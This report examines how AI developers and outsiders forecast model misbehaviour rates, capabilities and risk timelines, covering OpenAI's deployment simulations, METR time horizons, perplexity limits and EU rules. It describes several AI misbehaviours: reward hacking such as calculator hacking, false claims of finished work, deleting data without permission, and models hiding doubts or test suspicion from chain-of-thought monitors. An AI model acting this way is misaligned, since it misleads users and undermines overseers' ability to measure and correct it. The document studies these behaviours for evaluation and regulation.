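Williams and colleagues drew error bars around their forecasts, but these show only sampling error. For fabricated facts, the bar extends about 8 on either side of the forecast of 127. A 95% prediction interval that also allows for chance in the later sample runs from about 110 to 145, but the production rate was 322. Intervals calculated the same way for all 20 behaviours, using the paper's approximate sample sizes, would have contained only about 11 of the outcomes, when they should have contained 19.

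Wider intervals would have contained many more of the 20 outcomes. An interval that extends a factor of two either way turns a forecast of 10 into a range of 5 to 20. The next table shows how many outcomes the intervals would have contained at each width, with the same widths applied to GPT-5.2's old rates for comparison.

| Width of the interval | Outcomes inside, using the forecasts | Outcomes inside, using GPT-5.2's rates |
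|---|---|---|
| A factor of two either way | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| A factor of three either way | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| A factor of five either way | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

OpenAI would have needed a factor of about 2.3 for its intervals to contain 16 of the 20 outcomes, as 80% intervals should. It could have chosen nearly the same width in advance from past errors, as the National Hurricane Center does. The paper gives forecasts and production rates for nine kinds of forbidden content in both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Intervals using any factor between 2.1 and 2.3 would have contained 15 of those 18 outcomes, and 15 or 16 of the 20 for GPT-5.4. This is encouraging, but the team made the earlier forecasts after the fact. Those 18 cases also include none of the dishonest behaviours, and they give no sign of an error as large as the one on calculator hacking.

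All five forecasts that were off by more than a factor of two were too low. That would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if errors were independent and equally likely in both directions. The errors probably weren't independent, since all the forecasts came from the same simulator, but a developer that sees this pattern should still move its next intervals upwards. An interval from two thirds of the forecast to three times the forecast would have contained 17 of the 20 outcomes. A symmetric interval of about the same width on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 2.1 either way, would have contained 15.

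Even with good coverage, OpenAI's forecasts would not have beaten a baseline that used GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts. If OpenAI had stated 80% intervals running from a third of each forecast to three times it, and a regulator had applied the interval score to the natural logarithm of each rate, the average score would have been about 3.3. Intervals of the same width around GPT-5.2's rates would have scored 2.7 (lower is better). The whole difference comes from calculator hacking, without which the forecasts would have scored 2.3 and the baseline 2.7. If the regulator had only counted misses, the error on calculator hacking would have weighed the same as the one on emotional reliance, where the outcome would have been just outside the interval.

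### Three versions of one forecast

The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026 with the Open Science Framework, an online registry for research plans. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, more than three weeks after the measurement period ended. The team says none of its members looked at the outcomes until the next day. They then found mistakes in both registered baselines. They had miscalculated the estimates based on OpenAI's usual tests, and had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

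| Version | Better than GPT-5.2's rates | p-value | Better than the usual tests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Researchers commonly treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. By that standard, the simulation first failed to beat the usual tests, then beat them easily, and finally beat them narrowly. Williams and colleagues disclose all three results and warn readers not to treat the last one as confirmation. Both corrections made their method look worse, so there is little reason to suspect they chose the version they liked.

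A developer facing a penalty would have more reason to argue for the version it prefers. A regulator could prevent this by always scoring the first filing and treating any revision as a separate forecast with its own date. The regulator should also calculate the baselines itself. OpenAI calculated them in this case, and an error in one moved the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047.

Outsiders also have to trust the team about when it first looked at the data. The data for the measurement period existed from 26 March, and by 20 April OpenAI had been running GPT-5.4 for about six weeks. The first filing date is also slightly unclear. The paper puts it before the release, but the measurement period began on 12 March and was supposed to start seven days after the release, which implies a release on 5 March. The discrepancy hardly matters here, because no outcomes were available on either day. It would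 matter under a rule that required developers to file before release, so a regulator would need exact times for both the filing and the release.

### What the forecasts leave out

The grader was another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking. Using the same grader before and after release partly protects the comparison, because a grader that overcounts will do so both times, but the rates themselves could still be wrong. The grader also relies on the model's chain of thought, its written-out reasoning, to detect some kinds of dishonesty. For instance, it counts a fabricated fact only if the reasoning shows that the model doubted it. If a later model left such doubts out of its reasoning, the measured rate would fall even if the model misled users as often as before, and a forecast made with the same grader might still look accurate.

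The forecasts exclude business customers, software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, the coding tool Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. In coding work a model can delete files or use passwords without permission, so some of the most serious misbehaviour could occur in the excluded traffic.

People's use of ChatGPT also changes. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week while one model was in service than between one model and the next. Users were not the only cause, because OpenAI sometimes changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks. The choice of weeks is therefore an important part of the resolution rule, both for the outcome and for a baseline of "the same as last time". The team suspects its forecasts would have been better if it had replayed only the most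 recent conversations.

The method's hardest limit to overcome is its inability to detect rare failures reliably. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs at exactly that rate would be absent from about 37% of samples of 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss.

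The team made one forecast about misaligned behaviours it had not thought of, predicting that none would occur more than about three times in 100,000 replies. It based this threshold on its sample size. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 should appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Even if there were ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be below 5%, provided that the team's audit detects everything that appears at least ten times. The audit found nothing new. The team's evidence that the audit is that sensitive comes mainly from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking.

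A developer can measure rarer failures by replaying more of the conversations likely to cause them and then correcting for the skewed sample. If one conversation in a thousand concerned weapons, and a certain failure occurred only there, the developer could replay only those conversations and divide the resulting failure rate by a thousand. This works only if the developer knows which kinds of conversation are likely to cause the failure.

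In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic instead estimated the probability that each test query would produce a harmful reply, even when such a reply was unlikely to appear in testing. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added queries, so they could extrapolate from a small test to a release with up to a thousand times as many queries. The extrapolation relies on users asking the same sort of thing as the testers, a weakness it shares with deployment simulation. But a regulator could use it to ask for forecasts of failures that have not yet occurred.

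### Forecasts by outside evaluators

An outside evaluator has no access to ChatGPT conversations, but could replay public ones. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose participants agreed to publication in return for free use of older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts based on these replays were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. They were right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better, compared with 50% for guessing.

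Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. An outsider who used WildChat to forecast a rate of 10 per 100,000 would therefore need a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 110 per 100,000. That range is too wide to reveal most differences between successive models, but it could expose a developer whose own forecast was far too optimistic.

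The public conversations were least useful for behaviours linked to longer tasks with tools, where the average error was about 37 times as large as elsewhere. Most of the WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll replayed had only one or two messages from the user. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Without it, the average error for dishonest behaviours in the original three-model study rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times less accurate.

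Better public data would help outsiders make forecasts, but they still couldn't check them, because only the developer has the production data. Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four developers on WildChat, using one of OpenAI's models as the judge, but could test the method's accuracy against real use only for OpenAI's models. A regulator that wanted forecasts from several developers would have to give an evaluator access to each company's conversations, or at least to a sample the company didn't choose.

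### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has published forecasts for later models in its system cards, the safety reports for new releases, but it has not checked all of them. The *GPT-5.5 System Card*, published on 23 April 2026, estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 replies would break OpenAI's harassment policy before any other safeguards intervened. It called the method experimental and said that some estimates had significant biases.

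Nobody can fairly say whether that estimate was right. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, explains that the simulation had changed so much since April that the old forecasts were no longer comparable with GPT-5.5's production rates. The new harassment forecast, for GPT-5.6 Sol, was 8.6 per 100,000, down from 56. But OpenAI found no significant change in harassment between the two models when it simulated both with the new method, so most of the drop must be due to the change in measurement. A developer bound by the proposed rule would have to keep its old method running until it had checked the forecasts made with it. OpenAI said it would prioritise making such checks possible in future.

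The GPT-5.6 card gives readers a better idea of how far to trust its numbers. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the simulated rates with the real ones. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for dishonest behaviour. Several of the errors for dishonest behaviour were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI could base stated intervals on these figures, but it would have to widen the intervals to allow for changes in what users ask.

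In the card, OpenAI mostly predicts changes from one model to the next. For example, it expected sexual content that breaks its rules to rise by 40% and false claims of finished work to fall by about 30%. It called four changes significant, using a test that would wrongly flag up to one in ten unchanged behaviours. If it tracked about 20 behaviours, as it had for GPT-5.4, as many as two of the four could be false alarms.

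OpenAI also simulated its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol for coding, and predicted more serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, than with GPT-5.5. It reported an increase of similar size when it monitored the model's actual use inside the company. This tests the forecast, but the card describes the result in one sentence and doesn't give the rates.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again included a simulation of coding work by staff. Across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The sections on model safety and alignment contain no forecast for ChatGPT users and no check of the forecasts from July. The simulation may have been less lifelike than earlier ones. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.8% in the original conversations,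 which came from a mix of earlier models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so suspicion visible in its reasoning doesn't explain its better result. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and OpenAI reports in the card that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

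## Forecasts of what AI models will be able to do

OpenAI forecast its models' abilities three years before it registered any forecasts of misbehaviour. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 describes how the company used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's performance on two measures. Since then outsiders have published many forecasts of test scores, and enough of the results are now known to show how often the forecast ranges contained them.

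### Predicting loss from smaller models

GPT-4, like other language models, learned by guessing the next token in a vast amount of text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a model that predicts text better has a lower loss. OpenAI trained a series of small models with the methods it was using for GPT-4, measured their loss on code from its own codebase, and fitted the curve

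L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where C is the computing power used in training. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as C grows, and c is the part that no amount of computing power would remove. Suppose the removable part falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase in computing power. Ten thousand times as much computing power is four such steps, which leaves 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the removable part. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately.

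Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, and even small models show measurable improvement. Specific abilities are harder to predict than loss because many tasks require a long run of correct steps. If a task takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes the task 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 61% of the time. Nearly all small models would fail such a task, leaving forecasters almost nothing to extrapolate from.

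Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, using the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the rate itself. The method works only on problems that the small models solve at least occasionally. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the predictions were close, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The GPT-4 Technical Report also describes a task on which larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

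These predictions had no ranges, and OpenAI published them only after it knew the results. A developer could easily state an interval for loss in advance. But regulators are mostly concerned with abilities such as breaking into computer networks, and they can't tell from a forecast of loss when a model will acquire these abilities.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Outsiders usually forecast AI models' abilities by extrapolating public test scores. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of doing this on the known results of 38 models. They then used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which is based on people's comparisons of models' answers, and used that rating to predict its test scores. They forecast that by the beginning of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set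 of 500 real software problems. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the forecast was about six points too high. They had warned that it might be too low, because their method ignored recent gains from letting models use more computation on each question.

The AI Digest ran a larger test of forecasters, a survey in which 421 people, most with some experience in AI, predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Respondents could also give 80% intervals. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their predictions with the outcomes. The starting values below include results from OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024 while the survey was open.

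| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
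| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Across the five tests of ability, 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly the stated rate. With the other two questions included, the figure is 77%. Both figures are much better than the executives' 36% for stock market returns, but they are weaker evidence than 906 intervals would normally provide. Everyone was forecasting the same seven outcomes, so one surprise, such as the jump in revenue, made many people miss at once. Fewer than 40% of the respondents to each question gave a usable range, and those who did may have been better at it than the rest. Coverage also doesn't measure how wide the intervals were.

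The median forecast was closer to the result than a baseline of no change on every question except the last. That baseline is too easy to beat on tests of ability, because the best score on a test can only stay the same or rise. A regulator should compare developers' forecasts with a continuing trend, although the choice of trend can matter a great deal. The best score on FrontierMath before o3 was 2%. If the odds of a correct answer had kept growing in 2026 at the rate implied by a rise from 2% to 40.7% in 2025, the score would have reached 96% by the end of 2026. The same calculation gives 60% if it starts from the 24% that OpenAI announced for o3.

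### Forecasts for 2026

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would reach 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. It reached 53% by the end of 2025.

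Todd gave ranges for five forecasts. Three have held so far, and the other two were far too low. If these were 80% intervals, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of the five about 26% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of overconfidence. The size and direction of the misses are more informative. Some of the other forecasts run to the end of 2026 and could still miss, including a median of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue, which Todd thinks may be too high.

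One cause of the misses was a change in the trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Todd couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, and often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed that test scores would rise by a steady number of percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. Intervals based on errors from before the change would have been too narrow, as the Bank of England's fan charts were in 2021.

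Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027.

Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, publishes her forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For 2025 she overestimated nearly every test score but underestimated revenue, predicting $17 billion when the result was $30.5 billion. She gave 60% intervals for several measures at the end of 2026, including $60 billion to $300 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. She also listed five things that AI would still be unable to do, with about 80% confidence in each. One was writing from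 scratch a paper that a top mathematics or computer science journal would accept. AI has since done this, though someone who makes five predictions with 80% confidence should expect to get about one wrong.

Company leaders have mostly made predictions without ranges or probabilities. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. It wasn't writing 90% of the world's code by September, but in October Amodei said the figure was correct inside Anthropic. He had never specified whose code he meant or how to count it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change companies' output, which is too vague to score. Todd judges the leaders only slightly too optimistic overall. Things they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

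### METR's time-horizon intervals

METR's time horizon is a measurement of models that already exist, but forecasters often use it as the outcome to predict. METR has models attempt about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and records how often they succeed. It also estimates how long each task takes a human expert, and fits the curve

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model succeeds at 50% of 12-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 1.2 hours.

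To calculate the interval, METR draws groups of related tasks at random from its task set, allowing repeats, then does the same with the tasks in each group and the attempts at each task. It fits the curve again to the new data and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the resulting estimates forms the interval, which often extends a factor of two in either direction. For Opus 4.6, it ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. None of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours, and few were close to that, so the data hardly limited how high the estimate could go.

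The estimated horizon also depends on which tasks are included and how the curve fits the results. When METR excluded the tasks it had made public, the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. When it altered the data so that the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered record was strictly better. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it fell to 50% success at a shorter task length. Task lengths are uncertain too. METR found that 80% of individual experts' times were within a factor of about three of its estimate of a task's true length.

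*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that METR's confidence intervals for the time horizons of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, released 15 months later, overlap substantially although the later model was obviously better. The overlap overstates the uncertainty about which model is ahead. METR calculates each interval separately, but both models attempt many of the same tasks, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores. An interval for the ratio of the two horizons would probably be narrower than the separate intervals suggest.

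None of these intervals accounts for progress from one model to the next. When Cotra made her 2026 forecasts, the longest reported horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon to be roughly two and a half times as long. More measurements of Opus 4.5 would have narrowed its interval but would not have made that interval a better forecast for Opus 4.6.

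Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 60% interval from 15 to about 40 hours. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the matching 95% interval runs from about 8 to 75 hours, roughly a tenfold range. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 covered a twelvefold range. Her uncertainty about a year of progress was therefore no larger than METR's uncertainty in measuring one recent model, and whether such a forecast held would depend heavily on which tasks METR used. Cotra had warned that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

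### Settling a capability forecast

Most tests of AI ability stop being informative within a few years. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% legitimately, and companies have stopped reporting results. An interval from 88% to 93% would almost certainly contain the next score, but would be useless as a forecast. Tests can also change during the forecast period. OSWorld's maintainers replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the year that the survey respondents were forecasting.

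Results also depend on elicitation, the effort put into drawing out a model's ability with better tools, clearer instructions, more attempts or more time to reason. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 87% on SWE-Bench Verified assuming the best available methods, but only 54% for agents with little elicitation. This 33-point gap is larger than most forecasters' errors. On FrontierMath, OpenAI reported about 25% for o3, but the highest score in Epoch AI's own tests was 18.7%. A resolution rule therefore has to specify the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and who runs the test.

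METR tries several set-ups on a small group of tasks before it runs the main evaluation, then has people review suspected cheating. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks, and METR doesn't measure every model. In May 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models with no published time horizon. If developers chose which models to submit, they could leave out those that fell outside their forecast intervals.

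A developer has more control over its models' abilities than over most other outcomes it might forecast. Suppose it forecasts that its next model will score between 60 and 70 on some test. If the model scores only 57, the developer can train it for longer, and if it scores 72, the developer can release a copy saved earlier in training. The developer also decides when to release the model, which affects whether forecasts of dates, such as the timelines in the EU's Code of Practice, turn out to be right. Fixing a model to bring its misbehaviour rate into the forecast range at least helps users, but making a dangerous ability look smaller can put them at risk, particularly if the developer does this by testing less thoroughly and the model keeps the ability.

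The regulator could reduce a developer's control over the outcome of its own forecast by asking for conditional forecasts. The curve for GPT-4 gives a loss for every amount of computing power, so a developer could state an interval for each of several amounts, and the regulator could score the interval for the amount the developer later used. This would be harder for the stages after initial training, where developers keep changing their methods. An outside evaluator could run the tests on all finished models, including unreleased ones, on a date set in advance and with a fixed budget.

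Forecasts of a company's own risk ratings are even less reliable as a test. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings for four kinds of risk in 2025. OpenAI decided each rating itself, and in April it removed one of the four categories, persuasion, so nobody could settle that question. For the other three, the median forecasts of an increase were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three ratings rose. These forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge the respondents' accuracy.

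### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, which OpenAI could already predict in 2023, and it could also serve as a basis for limits on AI. The essay included OpenAI's own measurements. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

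On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Under Pachocki's version, developers would commit not to cross a given perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Such a limit is a promise rather than a stated interval, because it has no probability attached. But developers would need to forecast perplexity to know whether a planned training run would cross the limit.

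Even this smooth measure has departed from its trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Over nine months, the earlier line gives a fall of about 0.02 and the later line gives 0.12. The GPT-4 method may still work, because it predicts loss from computing power for a fixed way of training, and OpenAI may have used more computing power, changed its methods or both. A developer knows its own plans, so it could have predicted the change much better than an outsider with a graph of past releases.

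Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It includes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, its initial training. But Kaplan thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his example. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and would have reached a limit first, yet it scored 137 to o3's 149.

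Lorica (2026) says in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3's loss was also about the same as GPT-4o's, so models with roughly equal loss differed by 22 points. On Epoch AI's index, which seems to use a similar scale, the best score was recently rising by 15.5 points a year, so the gap equals more than a year of progress. An interval for ability based on loss alone would have to be at least 22 points wide.

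Kaplan's second objection was that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it gives Z a probability of zero. Since −log 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. Auditors would spot that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as cheating. A developer that can change its loss this easily could also move it into a stated interval.

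The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from people's intentions. He would also track overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit as one part of a wider agreement, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think an outsider could fairly easily build a shared set of test data. Without shared data, a stated interval for loss would mean something different at each company. OpenAI, for example, measures loss on its own code.

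## Timeline estimates in the EU Code of Practice and disclosure duties in US states

Several AI developers have agreed to tell the European Union when they expect their models to become more dangerous. The commitment is part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety and security chapter was written by independent experts led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. The forecasts go to a regulator that can impose large fines, but the Code doesn't require anyone to check them against what happened. California and New York have passed laws that restrict misleading statements about AI risks but don't require such forecasts.

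### What developers have to estimate

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. A company can show that it meets those duties by signing and following the Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies.

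Signatories divide each major risk into tiers according to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of how the company applies the Code, has three tiers for cyberattacks. A model in the second tier can, for example, carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the third can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, a company whose best model is in the second tier must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds that tier.

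The estimate "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", and the company must justify it and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. A range doesn't need a stated confidence level, so a company could write "between mid-2027 and the end of 2028" without revealing whether it expects to be right half the time or nearly always. Ranges in company profit guidance don't need a stated confidence level either.

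The August 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for companies, is more demanding. It has blanks for the probability that the developer will pass its current tier within a certain number of months, and for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the date when that will happen. The 10th and 90th percentiles form an 80% interval.

METR says these estimates are meant to help developers have safeguards ready in time, so a model that arrives earlier than estimated does more harm than one that arrives late. If a developer states a range of 8 to 32 months and reaches the tier in 5 months, it may not have finished the protections that the tier requires. A regulator could therefore ask developers to set a more cautious lower end, with only a 5% chance of an earlier arrival.

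Measure 3.4 of the Code also asks companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each risk, but they may do so in words such as "moderate" or "critical". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* regards the requirement as a major advance, because companies have typically only compared test results with capability thresholds. The change may be small in practice. OpenAI estimates systemic risks "where appropriate and practicable" using its tiers, which mostly describe capabilities. Even a numerical estimate, such as a 2% to 5% chance of a billion euros of damage, would be almost impossible to check from one company's record.

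Before releasing a model, companies must also describe how they intend to develop it over the next six months and how their more advanced models may differ in abilities and tendencies. A regulator could check these descriptions much sooner than a probability of disaster. But the Code requires only "high level" descriptions, so they need not include numbers.

### When an estimate turns out wrong

None of the Code's ten commitments requires a company to score its past estimates or sets a consequence for wrong ones. Under Measure 1.3, a company reviews its framework at least once a year after releasing a model, to assess whether its procedures suit its current models and those it expects over the next 12 months, and whether it has followed them. Reaching a tier two years early would not by itself mean the company had failed to follow the framework, because the framework contains only an estimate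 of the date. The company also has to keep the estimate up to date, so it would replace the wrong date with a new one.

The Code's introduction makes it even harder to hold a company to its forecast. In it, signatories "recognise" that the AI Office will treat what they submit about future developments as subject to change. Under Measure 3.5, they promise only "best efforts" to gather information relevant to timelines by monitoring their released models.

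When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, the Code requires it to leave a safety margin for uncertainty in its own assessments, and gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example. A company that had reached its last two tiers much earlier than it forecast would have good reason to leave a wider margin, which it would have to describe in its report to the AI Office. But the Code doesn't specify how to measure accuracy or how much wider the margin should be.

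A company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing a model would no longer hold. It has grounds to update its report if one of these conditions occurs or if new evidence shows that its risk assessment was materially inaccurate. The company has to correct its assessment of that model, but nobody keeps a record of how often its assessments were wrong.

The public may never see the estimates. Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office, however, gets the unredacted framework within five business days of the company approving it. Each update has a date, a version number and a list of changes, so the Office should gradually acquire a dated record of what each company expected. The Office could treat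 this record as a form of preregistration and score it without asking for new forecasts.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to its notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand documents and require corrective measures. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the AI Office can commission independent evaluations, with access to source code. It could use one to find out whether a model had already passed a tier.

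The fines cover breaches of the Act and incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request for information, but not poor forecasts. A company that honestly told the Office "probably 2028" and reached that point in 2027 would have given a poor estimate but not a false answer. If its own plans had already pointed to 2027, the answer would have been misleading, and the Office could ask for those plans.

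The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

### Settling when a tier has been reached

A company usually writes its own tiers and decides when a model has reached them, which gives it a lot of control over whether its forecast turns out right. OpenAI relies on a "holistic judgment" of test results and other evidence. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. That is sensible for safety, but it means the same forecast could be checked against the date when OpenAI can no longer rule the ability out or the date when somebody demonstrates it, and these could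 be many months apart.

It is also unclear which models count. Under the Code, the company estimates when it will "have" a model above its current tier, which could include one it hasn't released. OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. A resolution rule would have to specify whether unreleased models count.

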